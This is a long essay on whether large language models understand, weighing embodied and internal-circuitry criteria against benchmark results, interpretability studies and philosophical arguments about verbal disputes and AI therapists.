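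In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave models everyday descriptions of what happens in an imaginary world with altered laws of nature. The models had to infer the world's rules, state them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and then look for mistakes in their own work. Each stage took place in a fresh session, with only the text of the earlier stages carried over.

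In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration, as in ours. A second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, has made-up laws in four areas of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a combined 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

The mistakes in Decay World had a pattern. The models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got its size wrong by going back to the relations of real physics. The simplest world shows how that can happen. In our world, an object pushed from rest with a constant force travels

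d = ½(F/m)t²

so doubling the time quadruples the distance. If F = mv, the object moves at a constant speed of F/m, and

d = (F/m)t

so doubling the time only doubles the distance. A model that slipped back into real physics would rightly predict that the object goes further, but wrongly say four times as far.

A system that only recited physics would have trouble getting the directions right in a world with different laws, so the models had some ability to reason from unfamiliar rules. But they often fell back on familiar physics. Physics teachers see something similar in students who have learned Newton's laws but still talk as if a moving object needs a constant push. The models also missed many of their own mistakes. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model reported none when it reviewed its work.

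### Failing at something one can do

A student can get full marks by cheating without knowing the subject, or fail out of nerves despite knowing it well. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished performance, what someone does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that people readily say a language model's good score may hide incompetence, but seldom that a bad score may hide competence.

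Some tests require a skill besides the one they are meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of checking whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Judging grammar is a different skill from using it, and many people speak well but can't explain the rules.

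Comparisons with people can also be unfair. In one study, people beat language models at verb agreement in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation to answer correctly. Researchers tested an experimental model that could repeat its internal processing as many times as they allowed. In one example, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because something was "too big", and the model had to identify what that was. It first favoured "jars", but after more repetitions it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights hadn't changed, so the first answer was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

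*Agentic Large Language Models* uses "anthropodenial" to mean dismissing a capacity because a system doesn't exercise it in a recognisably human way. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term for a similar mistake about animals. A model that adds by an unfamiliar method can still be good at adding, as long as the method is general.

Explanations like these could excuse any failure. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. This reply is useful only because it predicts that models with a tool for counting will solve the puzzles. Lampinen's explanation passed a similar test, since the models he tested improved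 when he removed the disadvantage.

The distinction makes the ability view more plausible but less simple. If an ability is what a system could do under good conditions, defenders of the view have to say which conditions are good, and the dispositional answer to Kripke had the same problem. Chen and colleagues treat the gap between observed answers and a general ability as one reason to look inside a system, even for someone who thinks that understanding consists in what the system can do.

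### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

Exams for people include only a few of the possible questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few are usually enough because human misunderstandings are limited in number and fairly systematic. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short test will reveal the mistake.

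They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example or definition as right or wrong, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

The condition covers only the ways people misunderstand a concept. A model that can misunderstand it in other ways might answer every question in S correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

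"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce their own under constraints, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then acknowledged that it didn't.

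Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed about 40% each of the generation and editing tasks. Their failure rate for classification was 0.55, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled it so that guessing would score 1, which means the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. A forum post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that the doubling makes the failures look worse. The post halves all three rates, but the paper describes the doubling only for tasks where a guess has an even chance of being right, which seems to mean classification alone.

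The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise a definition and can't apply it, so a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. The study also made no formal comparison with people, so nobody knows how often those who give a good definition would fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about memorisation by counting only models that had also classified several examples correctly. These models did only modestly better on further examples.

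Some failures suggest that the models had no consistent representation of a concept. In a separate test, each model produced either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, and later judged whether it was an example without being told where it came from. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which works through problems step by step before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But step-by-step reasoning did not improve results on every test, since o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when models wrote, answered and graded their own follow-up questions.

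The claim that no human could give such a mixture of answers is too strong. Still, the results show that a good definition from these models was weak evidence that they could use the concept. If understanding is an ability, using the concept is most of what matters.

### One puzzle, five uses

Those models are now old, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar test on five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The test used ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC puzzles. Each example shows a grid of coloured squares before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid.

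Someone who has worked out the rule should be able to do more with it than solve the original puzzle. Beger and colleagues had the models write the rule as a computer program, say which of five further pairs of grids obeyed it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid. On the ordinary task, the three models named above got 84% to 89% right. Each of the five models managed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

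Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that did each of the five tasks correctly 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would pass all five on only about 59% of the puzzles (0.9⁵). Most of the models also ran with little reasoning time. But arithmetic doesn't explain why models frequently contradicted their own rule after writing a correct program for it. GPT-5.4's results also varied a good deal between runs. It passed all five tasks on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both.

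On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models completed all five tasks between 1% and 8% of the time. At least one person other than the puzzle's author had solved each puzzle, but only in its ordinary form, so there is no human score to compare with those figures. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

### Easy questions, asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested some of those stronger models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

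The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered each of the four questions four times. If c of the six answers to a question were right, the chance that four picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. The score for a family multiplies the chances for its four questions. This is severe. Suppose a model makes one mistake in all 24 answers. C(6, 4) is 15 and C(5, 4) is 5, so its score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or a third.

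On this measure the five best models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63%, although it got 91% right on a single try. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better, so their mistakes must cluster on certain questions.

The clusters are surprisingly small. When one of the top twelve models made a mistake in a family, it usually had trouble with only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models gave 78 wrong answers to that question and 11 to the other three combined. Evidently the models had the skill, but some detail of that question caused the errors.

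About 73% of all wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting, though only 58% of the questions included pictures. In about another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the altered detail, as with the feathers.

Giving a model more time to reason helps distinguish slips from missing abilities. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. The model therefore had the ability to handle the mathematical and symbolic questions but had lacked the time to use it. The limit on visual questions was something other than time, probably how the model takes in images.

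Four people answered one question from each family and got 91% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured whether they would be right 16 times in a row. In the larger pool from which Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and symbols, while the models did the reverse. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

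The exam shows that a person's pattern of strengths is a poor guide to a model's. We would be astonished if a colleague who could write difficult software miscounted mugs, because people learn to count long before they learn to program. The exam doesn't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

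### Problems with no stored answer

Other results from 2026 suggest the opposite. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC puzzles, puts players in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported.

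Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3% and, according to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. So if we ask whether S understands how to learn a new game, the S that scored 100% is Astra together with the adapted setup. Even a score of 70% can't come from stored solutions to these games, though developers may have spent the intervening months training models on games of the same general kind.

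New mathematics is better evidence still, because a proof that nobody has written can't be in the training data. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Zhang recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a construction that disproves the conjecture, and that nine outside mathematicians helped to check it. Kelly and colleagues mention two later results, both checked by computer. One is progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the other is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

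A system that finds proofs in a practical amount of time must have some way of telling promising steps from useless ones, which Blockhead lacks. A program could in principle find proofs by blind search, writing out every possible string of tokens and sending each one to a proof checker. But there are far too many strings to try, just as there are too many conversations to store in a table.

The models used techniques that people had published, as human mathematicians do. People also chose the problems and decided what would count as a solution. Zhang argues that this leaves out much of science, because no AI system has yet gone from raw observations to a complete new theory by itself. This limits what the evidence can show, but the proofs are still new.

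Someone who understands a theorem can do more than prove it. She can also say which assumption matters most, explain the main idea to a student, and guess which related conjectures are now in doubt. Researchers can test a model for each of these abilities separately, and after the results on rhyme schemes and coloured grids, it would be rash to infer them from the proof alone. If understanding is an ability, a system can have it for number theory and lack it for cluttered photographs, so it would be equally rash to dismiss the proof because the model miscounts mugs in a photograph.

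### From explaining behaviour to attributing a mind

When a model finds a proof and answers questions about it, the most natural explanation is that it believes certain things and is trying to show that they are true. Interpretationists hold that if such an explanation is good, the beliefs are real. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a strong version of this view for language models in 2025.

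As Millière and Buckner present it, Cappelen and Dever's argument starts with how we ordinarily talk about chatbots. Users constantly say that chatbots answer questions, and they mean it literally. We are good at recognising when another person has answered a question, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to distrust the same practice here. Answering a question, they argue, requires some grasp of what it asks, a belief about the answer and an intention to give it. If we are justified in saying that the model answered, we are therefore justified in attributing that grasp, belief and intention to it, without examining its activations.

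The first step of Cappelen and Dever's argument is the weak point. People also say that a search engine answers questions, and ELIZA's users treated it as a listener. Cappelen and Dever can reply that those descriptions stop fitting after a few exchanges, whereas descriptions of current models as answering questions still fit over long and varied conversations. This makes their argument reasonable for real systems, but Blockhead is as much of a problem for them as for other interpretationists.

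Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Whereas Cappelen and Dever argue from everyday description, Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models meet the conditions for belief and desire set by existing philosophical theories. They conclude that models have robust internal representations of the world, citing Othello-GPT among other evidence. But nearly every theory also requires a disposition to act on beliefs and desires, and they find the evidence for this inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can form and follow plans, but their outputs might not be stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

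*Humanity's First Exam* gives a rough idea of how stable models' answers now are, although it came out later and concerns answers rather than goals. If a model counts four mugs on five tries and five on the sixth, it is hard to say how many it believes there are. GPT-6.2 Astra's answers rarely vary like this. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it would get the same question right four times running 97.5% of the time, so it repeated most of its few mistakes. A system that gives the same wrong answer every time is a better candidate for having a false belief than one that is wrong now and then. To show that it had a false belief, researchers would also need to find it acting on the wrong number, for instance by setting out five saucers for four mugs.

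## Whether either criterion can be used to attribute understanding

A mistake such as setting out five saucers for four mugs doesn't settle whether a model understands counting. To settle that, we need an attribution condition, meaning a condition that justifies saying "S understands T". The embodied and internal criteria are both meant to supply one.

A usable criterion must correctly sort the cases nearly everyone agrees on, such as a mechanic who understands engines and a physics textbook that doesn't understand gravity. People must be able to check it with existing methods. If it sets a threshold, there must be a reason for putting it there. It must also apply to people and machines on the same terms, so that a machine doesn't fail for lacking something we don't require of people.

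*Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) defines functional understanding of a task as doing it at least as well as a human expert. This is easy to check for chess, and chess engines pass. But most people who understand chess play much worse than an expert, so they would fail. Lowering the standard to a club player's level would let many of them pass, but it is hard to justify choosing that level over the level of a beginner who knows how the pieces move.

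Checking is harder when the subject has no natural end. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) treats a domain as a set of questions, and understanding it as being able to answer them satisfactorily. Nobody can ask them all, so a tester has to settle for a sample. If a system gets at least 1% of the questions in a domain wrong, the chance that it correctly answers 299 chosen at random is at most

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

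so a perfect score on 299 questions is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. The calculation doesn't show whether 1% is good enough. The paper adds that an answer with an explanation is worth more, because the explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody asked. That is a better shortcut for people than for language models, which can explain one method of adding while using another.

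### From a question to a claim

Chen and colleagues propose five steps for anyone who wants to say whether S understands T:

1. Fix the system, for example one trained model without any tools.
2. Fix the target.
3. Choose an account of understanding, based on internal models, abilities or both, and decide whether to require a certain history or experience as well.
4. Match the evidence to the claim. Decide whether the evidence is part of understanding or only a sign of it, and narrow S or T if the evidence doesn't cover all of them.
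5. Judge whether S understands T.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a classic test of whether someone understands other people's beliefs. A character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman (2023) changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, failed to recognise that the character would now know the bag contained popcorn.

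Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many of the errors language models make on Ullman's altered stories came from gaps in what the models knew about the world. When the researchers spelled out what followed from details such as the transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared. Those errors are better evidence about the models' understanding of transparent bags than about their understanding of beliefs, so it was a mistake to conclude from them that the models don't understand beliefs.

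Whoever is using the procedure chooses between the embodied and internal criteria at the third step. Chen and colleagues deliberately don't endorse one account. Their steps can reveal that two people have been using different accounts, but not which account is better.

### Five cases under both criteria

One way to compare the criteria is to apply both to the same cases:

| System and target | Embodied criterion | Internal criterion |
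|---|---|---|
| Look-up table, on falling objects | No, it has no body | No, it stores distances but not how they depend on time |
| Person blind from birth, on "red" | No if she must have seen red, yes if other experience is enough | Probably yes for how colours relate to each other and to objects |
| Othello-GPT, on Othello | No, it has no body | Yes for legal moves, with no evidence that it represents winning |
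| Text-only language model, on "red" | No, it has never sensed anything | In part, since its activations carry some relations between colours |
| Robot run by a language model, on "push" | Yes for contact and action, no for needs | Open until researchers find what the robot represents about pushing |

Both criteria give the expected result for the look-up table, but the embodied criterion does so for a poor reason. EQUATION, which calculates distances from a formula, has no body either, so lacking a body can't be what makes the table worse. Chen and colleagues point out that the table might even have the better causal history, because its entries could be measurements of real objects falling through air. If a robot filled in the table itself by dropping balls and timing them, it would have sensed falling objects and acted on them, but it still couldn't determine how far a ball falls in 3.5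 seconds without dropping another one.

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report an argument that people understand "tickle" because they have bodies, and that understanding it means connecting the word to a sensation rather than to another word. By the same reasoning, someone who has never seen red doesn't understand "red", yet blind people reason about colours in much the way sighted people do. A more plausible view is that there are two things to understand, what red looks like and how colours relate to each other and to objects, and that a blind person who has never seen red understands only the second.

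She gets credit for that second target under the internal criterion, but the evidence comes from her answers, and nobody would insist on scanning her brain first. In her case, we are using the criterion much as we would use an ability account.

The two criteria give conflicting results for Othello-GPT. The embodied criterion's result is hard to defend, since people can play Othello by calling out moves and nothing in the rules depends on how the discs feel. A defender could say that contact with a game is enough to understand it, much as Chen and colleagues allow that contact with a virtual object might be enough to understand that object. The lists of moves might then count as contact, but the criterion would no longer require a body.

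The internal verdict is less clear than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's record of one square at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability of its top-ranked move. In a network trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered much. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that in a network trained on championship games, distant squares also mattered, as they would to an expert. But in Vafa and colleagues' coherence test, a network trained on random games did far better than one trained on championship games. Each kind of network looks better on one internal test, and the criterion doesn't determine which test matters more.

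Like the blind speaker, the text-only model has never seen red and has learned about colours from language. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits language models with functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not with "human-like, embodied, experiential understanding". Those three adjectives don't always apply together, since the blind speaker is human and has a body but has no experience of red. Anyone who thinks she understands "red" and the model doesn't must therefore point to a difference other than experience of red, such as the model's much poorer access to red objects. The evidence about the model is also weaker, because finding relations between colours in its activations doesn't show that it uses them.

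Whether the robot meets the contact and action conditions depends on where S ends. The whole machine has contact with boxes and can move them, but the language model alone may only send commands such as "go forward" to a separate controller. Even the whole machine might nudge a box, look, and nudge it again until it reaches a line, without representing weight or friction. It would then satisfy the contact and action conditions, but little inside it could meet the internal criterion. To test for more than this, researchers could look for an internal state that represents the box's weight, change that state to represent a heavier box, and check whether the robot pushes harder.

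### How much body is enough

The strict contact condition gives the wrong result for blind people, so a defender might require only that S has sensed something, not necessarily the target. The blind speaker meets this weaker condition, but so does a phone that reads barcodes. If the defender also requires action, a robot vacuum cleaner meets both requirements.

Harnad's version lies between these extremes, because it requires the senses only for some words and allows the rest to be learned from definitions. This is much more plausible, but it leaves open which words require the senses. A dictionary can usually be learned from many different starting sets of words, so "red" might require the senses with one set but not with another.

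Contact could instead be a matter of degree. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system might understand strawberries better if its connections with them are more numerous, direct or accurate. They also mention distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's connection with strawberries is less direct than the teacher's. But if both models gave the same answers to every question, it would be hard to say how the student's understanding was poorer, except that its connection was less direct.

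If understanding requires having needs, the vacuum cleaner doesn't understand anything, but probably no current AI system does either. This makes the criterion of little use to a doctor who has to decide which of two systems to consult, or whether to trust a particular answer. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a concept of understanding has to distinguish between AI systems and between their outputs, as well as between AI systems and people. An embodied theorist may reply that the doctor wants a measure of reliability rather than understanding. That reply is consistent, but it accepts that the criterion can't help the doctor decide.

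If understanding requires feeling, no one can currently check whether a machine understands. Goldstein and Stanovsky imagine a chatbot called Z, whose code, training data and weights are public. It excels on every test anyone will ever devise, but it seems to have no experiences. Someone could accept all the test results and everything researchers find in the weights, and still deny that Z understands because it isn't conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest using research on the brain activity that accompanies consciousness, but there is still no widely accepted way to measure experience in a machine.

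One could object that consciousness plays a necessary role in understanding, so Z is impossible. In that case, any system that passed every test would be conscious, so also requiring consciousness would never change the verdict on it. We also assume that other people are conscious, without checking, when we say that they understand something. That assumption is reasonable for people, but making it about machines would beg the question.

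### When the right circuit is in control

Goldstein and Stanovsky argue that nobody would need to look inside Z to rule out tricks, because a table stored on finite hardware would eventually run out of entries and some test would expose any reliance on coincidences. This is fair for a system that passes every possible test. Real systems have taken only some of those tests, so looking inside them can still help rule out tricks.

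Queloz and Beckmann's 2026 version of the internal criterion is the most detailed so far. They call a set of features, connections and circuits "sound" if its structure matches the relevant part of the domain closely enough, the match is not accidental, and the system could use it to do the task reliably. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has sound circuitry, the case activates that circuitry, the model applies it correctly, and the circuitry controls the output.

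Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one more symptom to ask about, and its leading answer was visual disturbances. Asking about these makes sense because the patient's other symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. But a model could give the same answer just because those words often appear together in medical text.

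The researchers traced which features activated which, and found that the patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of bile-duct problems, its alternative diagnosis. The model was apparently using a diagnosis, at least in this case.

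Other examples show why presence and control are separate conditions. Rai and colleagues (2025) found that language models could fail at balancing parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. By contrast, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) found that a version of GPT-2 trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did well partly by using the names of actors who happened to appear in favourable or unfavourable reviews. Changing an actor's name often changed the model's classification.

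Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from how reliably that understanding controls the model's behavior. Of two models with the same patchy test results, one might have only shallow circuitry, while the other might have good circuitry that seldom controls its behavior. The first may need more pretraining, while the second may need only further training in when to use the circuitry it has. This distinction is more informative than a verdict based on scores, and it could be useful to developers even if they never use the word "understanding".

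### What the internal criterion leaves open

A doctor using a commercial chatbot usually can't inspect its weights, and wouldn't have time to trace how it reached a diagnosis if she could. Queloz and Beckmann hope that developers will eventually certify, in their published reports on new models, which tasks are controlled by sound circuitry. Until then, the doctor depends on what the developer chooses to test and publish.

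Even with full access, the largest models are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer completely. Queloz and Beckmann reply that researchers can investigate one type of task at a time, and that evidence from small models shows what this kind of network can do. They also recommend behavioural tests, such as giving the model new cases and changing details that shouldn't affect its answer. That is sensible, but it means the evidence for meeting the criterion often has to come from performance. The traced diagnosis is only one case, and the researchers' diagram of it left out parts of the computation that they couldn't interpret.

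The criterion also needs a theory of what the internal states represent. Before researchers can say that a circuit matches the structure of a disease, they must justify saying that one state represents preeclampsia and another represents blood pressure. The match must also not be accidental. Since a network could have the same weights by chance, whether it meets the criterion probably depends on the model's history too.

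It is even less clear how many rules of thumb a system can use before it stops understanding. If several crude rules can together make sound circuitry, as Queloz and Beckmann think Claude's do when it adds, it's not obvious how to exclude the look-up table. Suppose the only task is to give distances for the whole numbers of seconds in the table. The table then has an answer to every question, and its entries match the real distances, not by accident.

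They could reply that the table doesn't represent how distance depends on time. But a system with a hundred rules, each giving a rough formula for a short stretch of time, represents some of that dependence, and adding rules would make it represent more. Queloz and Beckmann treat soundness as a matter of degree, relative to a task, a range of cases and a standard of correctness. Somebody still has to choose the standard, though the choice needn't be arbitrary. A system that calculates drug doses should meet a stricter standard than one that recommends films.

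The remaining difficulty is that we hardly ever apply the criterion to people. Medical schools give students exams and watch them treat patients, but don't look for circuits in their brains. Queloz and Beckmann answer part of this well by pointing out that, in people, the abilities to do something, explain it and notice mistakes in it usually go together, so an exam that tests one is fair evidence of the others. Language models often have one of these abilities without the others, so the same criterion can apply to both people and models but require different evidence.

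An example from Mitchell and Krakauer supports them. One test question gave a short argument that a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose the vote for life. The test-taker had to choose which statement fitted the argument: that grand theft auto is a felony, or that it isn't. BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people on such questions. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right statement. When they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing, which we wouldn't expect of a person with the same original score.

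But if brain research showed that excellent doctors rely on a jumble of shortcuts, we would be more likely to revise our ideas about which circuits are sound than to conclude that the doctors don't understand medicine. This suggests that the internal criterion partly depends on performance, and that performance isn't merely a substitute for evidence that is hard to get.

### Kinds, degrees and narrow claims

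Some researchers respond to these problems by accepting several kinds of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI has produced new members of "a larger zoo of related concepts". In their view, people typically understand through compact models of cause and effect that need little data, while language models use statistical relations on an enormous scale. Each might suit different problems. Pluralism explains why a test designed for people can be misleading when applied to a machine. But pluralists have to exclude some ways of producing right answers, because otherwise the look-up table would also have its own kind of understanding.

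Treating understanding as a matter of degree is also reasonable, since a student can understand gravity better in June than in January. But each account has its own scale. A fruit picker may have had more contact with strawberries than a plant biologist who has a deeper model of how they grow, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. People who have to make decisions also still need a threshold, just as a driving examiner must pass or fail a candidate even though skill is continuous.

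Narrow claims about what a model understands are easier to defend than broad ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes researchers as still deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write. The book also gives the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time. Language models can infer that the speaker may not think highly of the colleague. One can say that a model understands what this remark implies while leaving open whether it understands language, or what it's like to receive such a compliment.

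A claim of understanding can become too narrow to be useful. "This table understands how far balls fall in exactly two seconds" does not cover any other time. A useful claim has to cover untested cases, so whoever makes it should state the range and give a reason to expect success throughout it. Internal evidence is most valuable here, because a circuit that works for any pair of numbers supports a wider claim than a list of sums does.

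Beckmann and Queloz hope to move "beyond the binary question of whether LLMs understand" and study which kinds of understanding models have and how they fail. Dropping the binary question makes sense for language models in general and language as a whole, but less sense for a particular diagnosis, which a doctor has to accept or reject. The definition in Queloz and Beckmann's later paper allows a yes-or-no answer for a given case, along with degrees of depth and hold.

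### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Someone who uses "understand" for bodily acquaintance and someone who uses it for having the right internal model may not really disagree. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* gives a way to find out. It begins with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it requires being behind the squirrel at some point. Once everyone sees that the answer depends on which meaning is used, they have no reason to keep arguing.

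Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and checking whether the two sides can still state a disagreement. We could replace "understand" with two invented terms, *understand₁* for having sensed or acted on something and *understand₂* for having and using a suitable internal model of it. A text-only model doesn't understand₁ strawberries, but it may understand₂ some things about them.

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on the two systems' scores and on how both systems work, and they would presumably agree on which one to use for 3.5 seconds. By this test, their dispute is only about the word "understanding", unless they disagree about something else. Goldstein and Stanovsky similarly trace the wider debate to different definitions of understanding, especially over whether it requires consciousness.

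Much of the wider debate remains after the ban, however. People disagree about whether a system can form a good model of the physical world without a body, and experiments bear on that. They also disagree about whether a text-only model's words refer to anything and whether machines are conscious. The question about consciousness isn't verbal, even if nobody can currently answer it. The debate is therefore partly verbal, and separating the verbal part from the rest helps show which evidence matters.

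Queloz and Beckmann make the practical case for the word "understanding" by imagining a doctor who tries to do without it. She has received an unusual diagnosis from a model that scores 95% on a medical test. She can't tell from the score whether this diagnosis is one of the model's errors. She could check how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out. So she asks whether the diagnosis depends on the causes of the disease, whether it would stay the same if irrelevant details of the description changed, and whether it is consistent with the model's answers about treatment.

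These questions closely match what philosophers have proposed as marks of understanding, and none of them concerns whether the model has conscious experiences. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor has brought the concept back under another name. Their argument shows that she needs the distinction, but not that "understanding" is the only good name for it. Someone who prefers to call it "being reliable for the right reasons" can ask the same questions.

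Chalmers also points out that a verbal question can have serious consequences when laws or attitudes depend on a word, as with "marriage" and "torture". "Understand" could become such a word, because people tend to trust whoever they think understands their problems.

### An AI therapist

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has decoded the system's internal layers and found states that correspond to key features of anxiety. Dr A relies on its excellent test results. Dr E examines its training and its dealings with people, and Dr P asks whether it experiences anxiety. The four scientists can accept one another's findings and still disagree about whether the system understands anxiety.

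Suppose that a regulator allows a chatbot to work as a therapist only if it understands the conditions it treats. A clinic could use the chatbot if the regulator accepts Dr M's or Dr A's account, but not if the regulator follows Dr P and there is no evidence that the chatbot feels anything. The facts about the chatbot are the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues compare this with arguments about whether software is fair, in which people have reached different conclusions because they defined fairness differently.

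The regulator could avoid the word "understanding" and ask only whether patients get better. Chen and colleagues offer an AI psychiatrist that prescribes drugs as a more controversial case. Patient outcomes would be most of what matters there, but the regulator would also want to know how the system would treat patients unlike those in the trial. Internal evidence could help by showing, for example, whether the system chooses a dose based on the patient's other medicines or on the wording of the referral.

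Talking therapy is different because some patients want a therapist who knows what fear is like. A patient who refuses the chatbot for this reason may still agree with the regulator about how well it works. Chen and colleagues mention a finding that people value sympathetic words less once they know an AI system produced them. They suggest that abilities may matter most when we use AI as a tool, and that internal models may matter most when we study a system to learn from it. For a therapist or companion, history and experience plausibly matter more.

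History can matter even when it makes no difference to the system's present state. Suppose the AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another patient, Alex B, whom it has never met, is so similar that the same number of sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Judged only by its internal model, the system understands both women equally well, but many people would say it understands only Alex. Before assigning the system to Alex B, the clinic would have a practical reason to agree, because nobody could know that the model fitted her until somebody had talked to her.
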